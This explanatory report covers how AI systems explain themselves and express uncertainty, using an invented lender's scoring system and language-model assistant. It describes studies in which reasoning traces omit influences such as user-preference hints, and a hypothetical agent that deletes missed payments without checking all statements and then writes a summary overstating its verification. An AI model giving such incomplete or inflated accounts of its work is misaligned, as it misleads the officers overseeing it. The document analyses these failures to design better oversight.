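In a second experiment, 179 other people saw answers in nine styles, which combined "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. People's confidence clearly rose as the wording became more certain. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Following "I am not sure" with three paragraphs of reasons may therefore weaken the warning.

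Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, and in that subset people's judgements were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. But this reanalysed data from an experiment in which doubtful and confident wording was spread evenly over the questions, so nobody had used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

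Matching the wording also didn't help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. People chose the model's answer in 82 percent of their responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to do better, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find the right one.

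#### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Expressing doubt also helped people answer medical questions in a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues. Some of the 404 participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong ones. An impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. A plausible reason is that readers could take "It's not clear" to mean that medicine has no settled answer, rather than that the system's answer might be wrong.

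People may also simply like a modest tone. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played a word-guessing game with a language model's help. Medium uncertainty in the model's wording led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty. A developer who chose the wording by satisfaction alone could end up with an assistant that hedges mildly about everything, including the rules it has right.

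First-person doubt is useful only if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. Subtracting a fixed ten points from every stated confidence would therefore make answers on the easiest tasks look even less reliable than they already do, and might still leave answers on hard tasks looking too reliable.

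### Answering without knowing

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer when they should admit that they don't know. Its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks for facts in fields such as law, health and business. It defines the *hallucination rate* as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

The rate varies widely among the leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

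These percentages invite the same mistake as the rain forecast. A rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of the model's answers are wrong, because the reference class leaves out every question it got right. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions), from which one can work out approximate counts for some models:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Share of right and wrong answers that were wrong |
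|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 got the most questions right, but on more than half of the rest it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon got far fewer right but seldom gave a wrong answer. An officer could take an answer from Argon as a fairly good sign that the answer is correct, and an answer from Fable as a weaker sign, even though Fable is more likely to get a question right.

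The rate depends on whether a model answers, so it doesn't directly measure tone. The firm has also removed questions that had become too easy, and models would make fewer errors on everyday questions. But the figures show why the lender can't assume a plain, confident answer means the same thing from every model.

It can't assume that a model family will stay the same, either. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test was new, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The figure rose to 59 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, a more capable model. Officers who had learned how far to trust the assistant's answers could misjudge them after an update they didn't notice.

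### When the system's own confidence is unreliable

The safest replacement for a system's stated confidence is its record on similar cases. Suppose the lender checks 200 of the assistant's answers, each marked "90% sure", and finds that 140 were right. The lender could replace the label with "about 7 in 10 answers like this were right". If it splits the answers by topic, it might find that 95 of 100 answers on routine questions were right, but only 45 of 100 on disputed records. The overall figure would mislead officers about both topics, so the display should use the figure for each topic. The lender would have to repeat the check whenever the model changed.

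Evidence from older automation supports this approach. The National Academies cite a review of trust research that found information about a system's reliability helps people rely on it to the right degree. They also call for better ways to show that a system is near its limits, particularly when the system can't detect this itself.

A new system or a rare kind of case may have no track record to show. A precise number with no record behind it would be worse than no number, so the display should leave it out and show facts that the officer can check. For the assistant, these could be the rulebook passage it used or a warning that it found none. The lender could also ask the model the same question several times and flag answers that differ. Matching answers would be weak evidence that the model is right, because it can repeat the same mistake.

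The display should state any uncertainty before the answer, keep the explanation short, and give the next step: "No rule found for joint accounts. Ask the credit policy team before deciding." If nobody is available to ask and a mistake would be serious, the lender should stop the assistant from answering that kind of question.

The applicant's letter doesn't need a probability of repayment, since she can't use it to decide anything. It should call her score "38 points" so that she doesn't read it as a percentage. The uncertainty that matters to her is whether the data is correct, and she may be the only person who can resolve it. The letter should say, for example, "We counted a missed payment in March. If that is wrong, send us your bank statement by 30 June and we will score you again."

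## Showing the reasoning of language models and agents

Unlike the scoring system, the invented lender's language-model assistant can give officers a long account, in ordinary words, of how it worked towards an answer. Before answering, most leading models now write a *reasoning trace*, a step-by-step text in which they may restate the question, try an approach, check the result and start again. Developers train models to do this because it improves their answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

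A trace reads like an explanation because it resembles a person thinking aloud. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares traces to what a tutor might say while helping someone study. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" add to the impression. An officer who knows how people talk through a problem will read the trace the same way, and assume that its steps are the model's reasons and that none is missing.

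A reasoning trace is more output from the same model that writes the answer. The trace affects the answer, because the model uses the text it has already written to produce each new word. But other things can affect the answer too, and the model may leave them out of the trace. The three bars in the credit letter are different, because the lender takes them directly from the points that the system added up.

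### What products show

Many users never see the trace itself. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared what seven providers showed in March 2026. In their chat products, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text.

A company that builds its own product on one of these models, like the invented lender, may get less. According to OpenAI's guide in November 2026, the company's programming interface does not return the text of the reasoning. Developers can pass encrypted reasoning back to the model for its next turn, but they can't read it. According to Anthropic's documentation in July 2026, its interface hides the text by default on Claude 5 and later models, but developers can ask for a summary. Chen and colleagues list the full text as available to developers for Claude Opus 4. This seems to be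 a mistake, because *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, the Korean edition of Anthropic's guide to extended thinking, describes summaries for Claude 4 and later, and directs developers who need the full text to the sales team.

Developers can read the full traces of models they run themselves, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open models, tells them not to show the raw text to end users.

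A summary is easier to read than the reasoning trace but may misrepresent it, and the trace may already have left out something that influenced the answer. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it.

Small changes in wording could matter as well. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) reports that, in an online experiment with 68 people who were checking facts, expressions of certainty in a model's rationale increased trust and confidence in the decision. If the trace contains "I'm not sure this rule still applies" and the summary has only "the rule applies", the officer loses a good reason to check.

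### What a trace can leave out

Researchers can test for omissions without knowing what goes on inside the model. They ask a question, add a hint that points to a particular answer, and ask again. If the hint changes the answer, it influenced the model. They then look for any reference to the hint in the trace.

Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant, "Does a payment that arrived two days late count as missed? I think it does." The assistant answers yes, and its trace discusses only the lending rules. The officer then asks the same question without the second sentence, and the assistant answers no. If this happens repeatedly, the officer's opinion was influencing the answer, and even a careful reading of the trace would not have revealed it.

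In more than 9,000 tests of this general kind on 11 leading models, researchers found that the models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted. Telling the models that someone was watching them did not help. Instructing them to report hints did help, but it also led them to report hints that did not exist and made their answers less accurate. The researchers considered hints about what the user would prefer especially dangerous, and these are also the hints an officer is most likely to give by accident.

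When the researchers asked directly whether the models had noticed the hints, the models answered yes. These answers don't justify the researchers' inference that models see influential information and choose not to report it, because models that invent hints when told to report them might also answer yes to a leading question. Comparing a model's answers with and without the hint is better evidence of the hint's influence, since it doesn't rely on the model's own account.

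No layout can restore a reason missing from the text. An officer is no more likely to notice the gap than the applicant was to notice the missing 50. The lender can reduce the problem by training officers to ask neutral questions. It can also run a sample of real questions twice, with and without the officer's opinion, and count how many answers change.

### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

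Even when an influence appears in the trace, people may not recognise it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers could tell which sentence in a trace had influenced a later one. The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving school arithmetic problems. The problems were easy so that readers could concentrate on the connections between sentences.

The researchers picked a target sentence in a trace, deleted one of the sentences before it, and had the model write the target again. A language model rated how similar the two versions were in meaning. If they differed enough, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as crucial to the target. They made the model always choose the most likely next word, so the deletion was the only difference between the two runs.

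Eighty people then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and offered four earlier sentences, only one of which was crucial. As a hint, people saw how the target would begin without the crucial sentence. They chose correctly 29 percent of the time, while guessing would have given 25 percent. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. Neither a technical background nor familiarity with traces made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

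On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40 percent of the time. (The abstract gives 42 percent, which is not possible with 25 questions.) People scored 37.8 percent on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent on those from Qwen. The Qwen score is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that something was drawing people to the wrong sentences.

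#### A worked example

In one of the problems, for example, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60 percent of that price. DeepSeek-R1 calculates in its trace that a pair costs $8 and that eight pairs cost $64. The next sentence, the target, is "Wait, is that right?"

People had to choose between the trace's opening words ("Okay, let's see"), a sentence restating the prices, a remark that every other glass is cheaper, and the calculation that 60 percent of $5 is $3. Most chose the calculation, which seems the obvious thing to double-check. The correct choice was "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model went on to state the total cost without stopping to question its result.

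Readers could hardly have guessed this, so the example supports the claim that models use language in ways readers don't expect. But it shows only that the deleted opening words affected the next sentence, not that they affected the answer. The model had already calculated $64 before the target sentence, and it could easily have given that answer with or without a pause to check. To learn whether the deleted words affected the answer, the researchers would have to let the model finish both versions and compare the results.

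The test can also miss sentences that matter. In another problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most people chose an early sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many. The researchers marked this wrong because deleting that sentence made little difference to the target. But the problem itself and the sentence just before the target state the same fact, so the model could still use it. The people who chose the early sentence had identified a good reason for the multiplication. Testing feature attributions by removing one input at a time has the same weakness when two inputs provide the same information.

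Always choosing the most likely word may also exaggerate some effects. Suppose the model has a 51 percent chance of writing "Wait", which begins a check, and a 49 percent chance of writing "Therefore". A trivial deletion could reverse those odds and make the two runs look completely different. Running each version 100 times with the model's normal randomness would show whether the deletion reduced the chance of a check from 51 to 49 percent or from 90 to 10.

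The experiment shows that people reading a trace can't predict how deleting a sentence would change the next one, but not that they misunderstand why the model answered $64. The result still matters to the loan officer, who may read "the rule allows three days, so this payment is not missed" and assume that the conclusion depended on the rule, although the word "so" in a trace is weak evidence of that.

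### Text that is useful to the model

Traces may be poor explanations partly because developers want them for something else. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how well different kinds of trace work for models and for people. They trained four small models to answer questions about when events happened, using one of four kinds of text: traces by DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and short traces that an algorithm built from the relevant facts and so were known to be correct.

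Training on the R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The correct traces were among the worst for training, along with deliberately incorrect ones from the researchers' earlier work.

The researchers then showed five examples to each of 100 people, 25 for each kind of text. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 125.) The people rated what they read on a five-point scale:

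| Text | "I could follow each step" (higher is better) | Mental demand (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of R1 traces | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct traces | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The traces that usually trained the models best were therefore the hardest for people to follow. The paper reports these figures as medians, but they are probably averages, since people gave whole-number ratings.

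The study covers one kind of question and a few small models, so it doesn't show that useful traces have to be hard to read. R1's traces also tend to be wordy, and their length alone may have lowered the ratings. The ratings measure only perceived understanding, and people often overrate how well they understand a system. Even when rating "faithfulness", people judged whether the reasoning fitted the facts in the passage, not whether it matched what the model had computed.

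Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning traces to improve performance and write separate explanations for users. That makes sense for readability, but a separate explanation can describe what the model did even less accurately than the trace, and its clarity may make officers less likely to doubt it.

### Following, knowing and judging

Researchers have tried to make traces more useful by redesigning how they are displayed. A new design can help in any of three ways, and success in one is not evidence of success in the others.

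In the late-payment example, the officer *follows the text* if she can tell that the assistant first looked for a rule on late payments and then for exceptions. She *knows what the model did* if she can tell what its answer depended on, including her own opinion. She *judges the answer* correctly if she can tell whether the lender's rules really count the payment as missed, which she could do with the rulebook alone, without opening the trace.

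#### Finding the way through a long trace

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mainly helps readers follow a model's reasoning trace. One participant compared the raw trace to a book without chapters. ReTrace uses a language model to divide the trace into four phases (defining the problem, a first attempt, checking and revising, and the final answer) and summarize each. Readers see the phases either as blocks that fill the screen or as a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

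Eighteen people used both designs and the raw text, with a different problem each time. Their descriptions of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either design, compared with 1 for the raw text. They reported less workload with the blocks and found the task easier with the timeline. They did not work significantly faster with either design.

When people estimated what percentage of the trace the model had spent on checking, their median error was 0.3 percentage points with the new designs and 14.6 with the raw text. This is the most dramatic result, but it is less impressive than it looks because the new designs displayed that percentage and people only had to read it.

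The designs did not help people judge whether the answer was correct. Of the 18 people, 17 judged accurately with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. With harder problems, the designs might have helped, or a tidy layout might have made wrong answers more convincing.

#### Finding errors

Chen and colleagues built *ReasonDiag* to look for mistakes in reasoning traces that may have more than 100 steps. It splits a trace into sentences and identifies which ones each conclusion relies on. It checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it.

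One trace from DeepSeek-R1 shows why this could be useful. The model had to find how many at bats a New York Yankees player had in 1977. Early in the trace, it gave a player's statistics, adding "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figures as established fact, although the model had found no new evidence. Tracing the error back would show a reader that the answer rested on a guess, which the last few steps alone gave no reason to suspect.

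ReasonDiag's automatic checks produce many false alarms. On 13 traces that people had checked by hand, it found an average of 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, when asked to check each sentence, found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were right. Suppose a trace has 100 checkable sentences, ten of them wrong. At the rates above, ReasonDiag would flag 26 sentences, eight of them wrong and 18 correct, and would miss two errors. Checking 26 sentences is better than checking 100, as long as the reader doesn't assume the unflagged sentences are correct.

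Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They had no other display to compare it with, and the researchers did not report how many errors the participants found. Ratings have matched test results poorly elsewhere, so these show little more than that the participants liked ReasonDiag.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured how well people found errors. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, including plain numbered steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They kept only the 27 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for the errors and rated the formats.

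| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then applied | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps worked best, though slightly more people preferred the plan. These percentages come from small samples. Each person judged each format once in this part of the study, so 95.5 percent is probably 21 of 22 solutions. The false alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent are probably two of 26 and five of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 percent is less likely to be chance.

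Some of the comparisons are also uneven. For questions about facts, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in two formats, the series of smaller problems and the template, so the mix of tasks differed between formats. The comparison between plain steps and the plan avoids this problem, but each format came from a different prompt, so the wording differed as well as the structure. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, and headings and plans may get in the way in a text that short but be necessary in one with 100 steps.

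People also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37 in the six formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since readers agreed this little about a four-step solution, it is less surprising that readers of longer traces fail to identify the crucial step.

#### Deciding whether to accept an answer

The largest of these experiments tested whether a diagram helps people reject bad reasoning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, turned rationales from GPT-5.4 into argument maps, in which lines connect each conclusion to the statements for and against it. Some participants saw these maps, and others read the same content as text with headings and bullet points. Because the wording stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of format better than one that changes both.

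The 204 participants solved either verbal logic puzzles or visual pattern puzzles. For each of 15 questions, they gave an answer, saw the rationale, and could then change their answer. Five of the rationales supported a wrong answer.

On the word puzzles, people who saw the maps followed wrong rationales 14 percentage points less often and corrected errors 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. The maps made no reliable difference on the easy ones. On the picture puzzles, people who saw the maps corrected errors 23 points less often and wrongly rejected correct rationales 19 points more often.

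Wang and colleagues think the maps failed on the picture puzzles because the maps were separate from the pictures. People had to keep a pattern in mind while reading an abstract diagram about it, and several asked for highlights on the pictures themselves. This fits the principle that a display should put things close together if people have to combine them.

People rated the maps less satisfying than text on the word puzzles, where the maps helped, and more satisfying on the picture puzzles, where they did harm.

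#### What none of the displays tested

Taken together, the experiments cover only part of what an officer might want from a trace:

| Study | People | Following the text | Knowing what the model did | Judging the answer or its steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felder and colleagues | 18 | Better summaries of the strategy and less effort | Not tested | No better than raw text |
| Chen and colleagues (ReasonDiag) | 16 | High ratings, no comparison | Not tested | High ratings, no comparison |
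| Wang and colleagues | 204 | Maps felt harder than text on word puzzles | Not tested | Better on hard word puzzles, worse on picture puzzles |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 | Plain steps rated easiest | Not tested | Plain steps best for finding planted errors |

The empty column is a serious gap because interfaces increasingly show traces beside the answers and present them as a form of transparency (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Too Much?*). In the argument-map experiment, the researchers chose the answers, including the wrong ones, and GPT-5.4 wrote arguments for them, so the rationales did not record how a model had reached an answer. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can spot a bad argument, but it can't show whether they understand the model.

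The lender's label should therefore not overstate what the display shows. "Notes the assistant wrote while working" is accurate, but "How the assistant decided" is not. The officer mainly needs to judge the answer, so the most useful thing on the screen is the rulebook passage that settles the question. A few plain steps can connect that passage to the case. If the lender has the full trace, it can put it behind a link for anyone investigating a mistake.

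### Agents that act

A language model can also work as an agent that takes actions through other software. It does this by making *tool calls*, which are requests to run a search, open a file or change a record. OpenAI's guide describes models that reason between calls. The person in charge then has to understand a series of actions as well as a text.

Suppose the lender lets its assistant handle disputes as an agent. The applicant says she made the payments that the lender recorded as missed, and sends her bank statements. The agent opens her file, reads the statements, deletes the missed payments and runs the scoring system again. Her score rises from 38 to 52, so the agent drafts a letter approving the loan. It has made 40 tool calls in a few minutes, and an officer has to decide whether to send the letter.

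The officer could see three kinds of record:

- *The plan*, which the agent writes before it starts. It shows what the agent intends to do, and the officer can still change it.
- *The action log*, which the software around the model keeps automatically. It shows which files the agent opened and which records it changed.
- *The summary*, which the agent writes at the end. It is the quickest to read, but it is the model's own account and can have the same gaps as a trace.

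A reliable action log is direct evidence of what the agent did, whereas nobody can yet read a reasoning trace and be sure what an answer depended on. The log doesn't show why the agent acted, but the officer may not need to know. If the agent deleted a missed payment from March without opening the March statement, the deletion was unjustified whatever the model wrote about it.

The summary might read, "I checked the bank statements and corrected the record." This could be true even if the agent had opened only the April statement. An officer who read only the summary would probably approve the loan. The display should put each claim in the summary next to the log entries that support it: "Checked bank statements: April only. Deleted missed payments: March and April." The officer can then see the mismatch between the months without searching through 40 entries.

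Nobody can read every entry for every case, so the log also needs an overview. The blocks and timelines in ReTrace suggest showing the officer a few stages and letting them open the ones that look doubtful. But in ReTrace a language model groups the entries and summarizes each group, and it could hide the one action that mattered under a heading like "Routine checks". Fixed rules are safer for deciding what must stay visible. Without interpreting any text, the software can detect that the agent changed a record, sent a message outside the company, failed to open a file or did something that was not in the plan. In this case, those rules might flag four of the 40 entries.

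The plan can also save reading time because, as in drone operations, an officer who knows it needs to see only the departures from it. But an agent with a sensible plan may still act badly. For example, it may plan to "check all relevant statements" but open only one before carrying on. Plans are more useful if the software can check the result of each step, as it can with "open the March and April statements before changing the record".

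Timing matters most for actions that are hard to undo. If the agent asks for approval 40 times, the officer will soon approve everything without reading. A single request before the agent changes the record would get more attention, especially if it shows what is missing: "No March statement found. Delete the March missed payment anyway?" Showing that a file is missing is better than showing a model's description of its own doubts, because the officer can check for the file.

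The recent experiments on traces support these suggestions only indirectly, because their participants read solutions to puzzles, arithmetic problems and factual questions, and none had to supervise an agent that was changing records. Lim and colleagues list traces that alternate between text and actions as a separate type but did not test them. Their method would still transfer well. The lender could plant an error in some practice cases, such as a statement for the wrong month, and give some officers only the agent's summary and others the summary with its matching log entries. It could then count how many wrong approvals each group stopped and measure how long each group took.

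## Testing whether people understood

The applicant in the invented credit example may read a faithful, well-designed display and still believe that she lost 62 points. The lender can detect this only by asking her questions that she would answer differently if she had misread the display. Researchers who develop explanations rarely run such tests, and many of the studies they do run measure something other than understanding.

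### How rarely researchers test

The estimate that fewer than 1 percent of papers test explanations on people comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team searched Scopus, a database of research papers, for titles and abstracts that paired a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" with "AI" or "machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. They then narrowed these to the 253 that also contained a phrase like "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of these, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method with people in some way, which is 0.7 percent of the original 18,254.

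That figure is probably too low. The second search did not include the terms "user study" or "participants", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants". But even if the true number of tests were ten times as high, the share would still be only 7 percent, as Suh and colleagues point out.

In narrower sets of papers, a higher share include tests on people, though still a minority. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated a method with users. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found user studies in 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations (31 percent). It also found that only 7 of 100 papers proposing a method compared it with another method in a user study.

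Some of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many asked little more than whether people thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was clearly worse.

### What explanations do on average

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that explanations improve decisions slightly and are moderately linked with trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between right and wrong answers. People given an AI's advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the advice alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A difference of 0.09 means that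 a typical person given an explanation would do better than about 54 percent of people given only the advice, where 50 percent would mean no benefit.

Even this may overstate the benefit. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias. In studies with a low risk, it was only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ reliably from one another.

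Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found mixed results in 20 papers on explainability. Some reported more trust, while others reported more mental effort, slower work or no gain in trust.

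Neither meta-analysis shows whether explanations improve understanding. Atf and Lewis looked at trust, and Haag left out studies that asked people to predict what a model would do. Even if one did, the lender couldn't use an average over many displays to determine whether its own letter works. Individual experiments do show that some explanations improve measured understanding.

### A test the lender could run

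Suppose the lender wants to compare its original display (the score and three bars) with the new letter, which adds the starting score, the pass mark and the rule that card use stops costing points at half the limit. It could proceed as follows:

1. *Write the questions, the right answers and a target.* The target might be that 80 percent of readers know which change would get the applicant approved. Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, point out that a measure does not come with a pass mark. The lender has to set one according to what a misunderstanding would cost.
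2. *Try each display on ten people.* Ask them to explain it in their own words. If 30 percent of readers would make a particular mistake, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the ten will make it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Fix any obvious problems before paying for a larger test.
3. *Recruit people who resemble real applicants, and assign them to three groups at random.* One group sees only the score and the refusal, one sees the bars as well, and one sees the letter. The first group shows how much people can work out without any explanation.
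4. *Ask half of each group what they expect.* Before they see a display, ask them what score everyone starts from. Don't ask the other half, because the question may prompt people to look for the answer.
5. *Show several applicants' files, including some that the system scored wrongly.* Ask for ratings first, then put the test questions while people can still see the display. Record how long they take.
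6. *Ask people to explain the decision.* Leave this until last, because explaining something can itself improve understanding.

The main questions could look like this:

| What it tests | Question | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a new case | Another applicant has the same missed payments and nothing else on file. What is his score? | 36 | 86 (everyone starts at 100) |
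| Predicting after a change | The applicant with 38 points cuts her card use from 90 to 60 percent of her limit. What is her new score? | 38 | 40 (points return gradually) |
| Spotting an error | A 19-year-old gets 8 points for a 20-year credit history. Is the score right? | No | Yes (the points add up) |
| Knowing the limits | How likely is someone with 38 points to repay a loan? | Cannot tell | 38 percent |
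| Deciding | The applicant with 38 points wants to reapply in the spring. What should she do first? | Cut her card use to half her limit | Deal with the missed payments (the longest bar) |

Each question has four options, always including "cannot tell", as in the credit experiment by Xuan and colleagues. If that option appeared only on the question about repayment, it would reveal the answer.

A test for loan officers needs one more group, which sees the system's recommendation without an explanation, as in the radiology experiment by Genc and colleagues. Otherwise the lender can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendation.

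### What each measure shows

#### Ratings

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Hoffman and colleagues provide a satisfaction scale on which users rate, for example, whether an explanation seems complete and is useful for their goals. They also provide a similar checklist that researchers who did not build the system should use to judge whether an explanation is good in itself.

*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, has separate scales for whether an output makes sense and whether people grasp how the system produced it. Both scales are highly consistent, with Cronbach's alphas of 0.90 and 0.94. Alpha approaches 1 when people answer related questions alike. But people who have all misread a display in the same way can also answer consistently, and the researchers note that self-reports cannot reveal a misinterpretation.

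*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows how badly ratings can mislead. Its 189 participants chose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw useful explanations, another saw placebic ones, which gave no new information, and a third saw none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

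People found the useful and the placebic (empty) explanations equally satisfying, but those who had seen the useful ones made smaller errors in the test. A satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed this difference. Compared with the group that had no explanations, people who had seen useful ones earned significantly more in bonuses for accuracy, but the difference in average error was not quite significant.

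The same problem affects studies that relate one rating to another. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people and found that those who considered an AI system more explainable also felt they understood it better. Rehman acknowledges that this does not show that they understood it. The gains in the caption study by Truss and colleagues do not show comprehension either.

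Ratings are still useful for finding out whether a display annoys people or seems like too much work. The lender should collect them before the test questions, because struggling with the questions can change how people feel about the display.

#### Predicting a new case

In *forward simulation*, people predict the system's output for a new case. The lender should use cases that people can't solve by repeating a number from the display.

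*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a way to measure how much explanations help each person predict a model's output. People studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The paper attributes any improvement to the explanations, but some could come from studying the examples a second time. Adding a group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much.

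People can also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of values over time. A highlight on each graph supposedly marked the part the AI had used. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped the true part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. People had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it.

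People predicted worse when the highlights were 70 or 55 percent correct than when they were 100 percent correct, while the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some people did well above chance. Less correct highlights mainly reduced the number of people who predicted accurately, rather than lowering everyone's score a little. The lender should therefore look at individual scores as well as the average. An average score of 55 percent could mean that everyone half understands the letter, or that about half of the readers understand it and the rest don't, and each problem needs a different fix.

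Some people in the experiment predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Block and Ragan (2020), in *Micro-entries*, likewise warn that someone may predict correctly without knowing why the prediction is correct. A simple remedy is for testers to ask for a reason and a confidence rating with each prediction.

#### Predicting after a change

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the term *counterfactual simulation* for a task in which people change an input themselves to get a different output. In the credit example, the lender could ask people to name one change that would get the applicant approved, which is close to what a real applicant needs to work out. In an easier version, people are given a change and predict the output.

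Some of the changes should have no effect. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, each change had a 50 percent chance of altering the output, so someone who always expected a difference would be right only half the time. The lender also needs cases where common sense gives the wrong answer. Most people know that paying down a card is good for their credit, so they could recommend it without reading the letter. Only someone who understands the rule will know that going from 90 to 60 percent of the limit has no effect.

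#### Spotting errors

Cases that the system scored wrongly show whether people can judge its limits, but the lender must also count how often people flag correct scores. Suppose people with the letter flag 70 percent of the wrong scores and 40 percent of the right ones, while people with the bars flag 50 percent and 10 percent. The letter group catches more errors, but it is worse at telling right scores from wrong ones. The gap between its two rates is 30 points, compared with 40 for the bars group. The letter may just have made people more suspicious of the scores in general.

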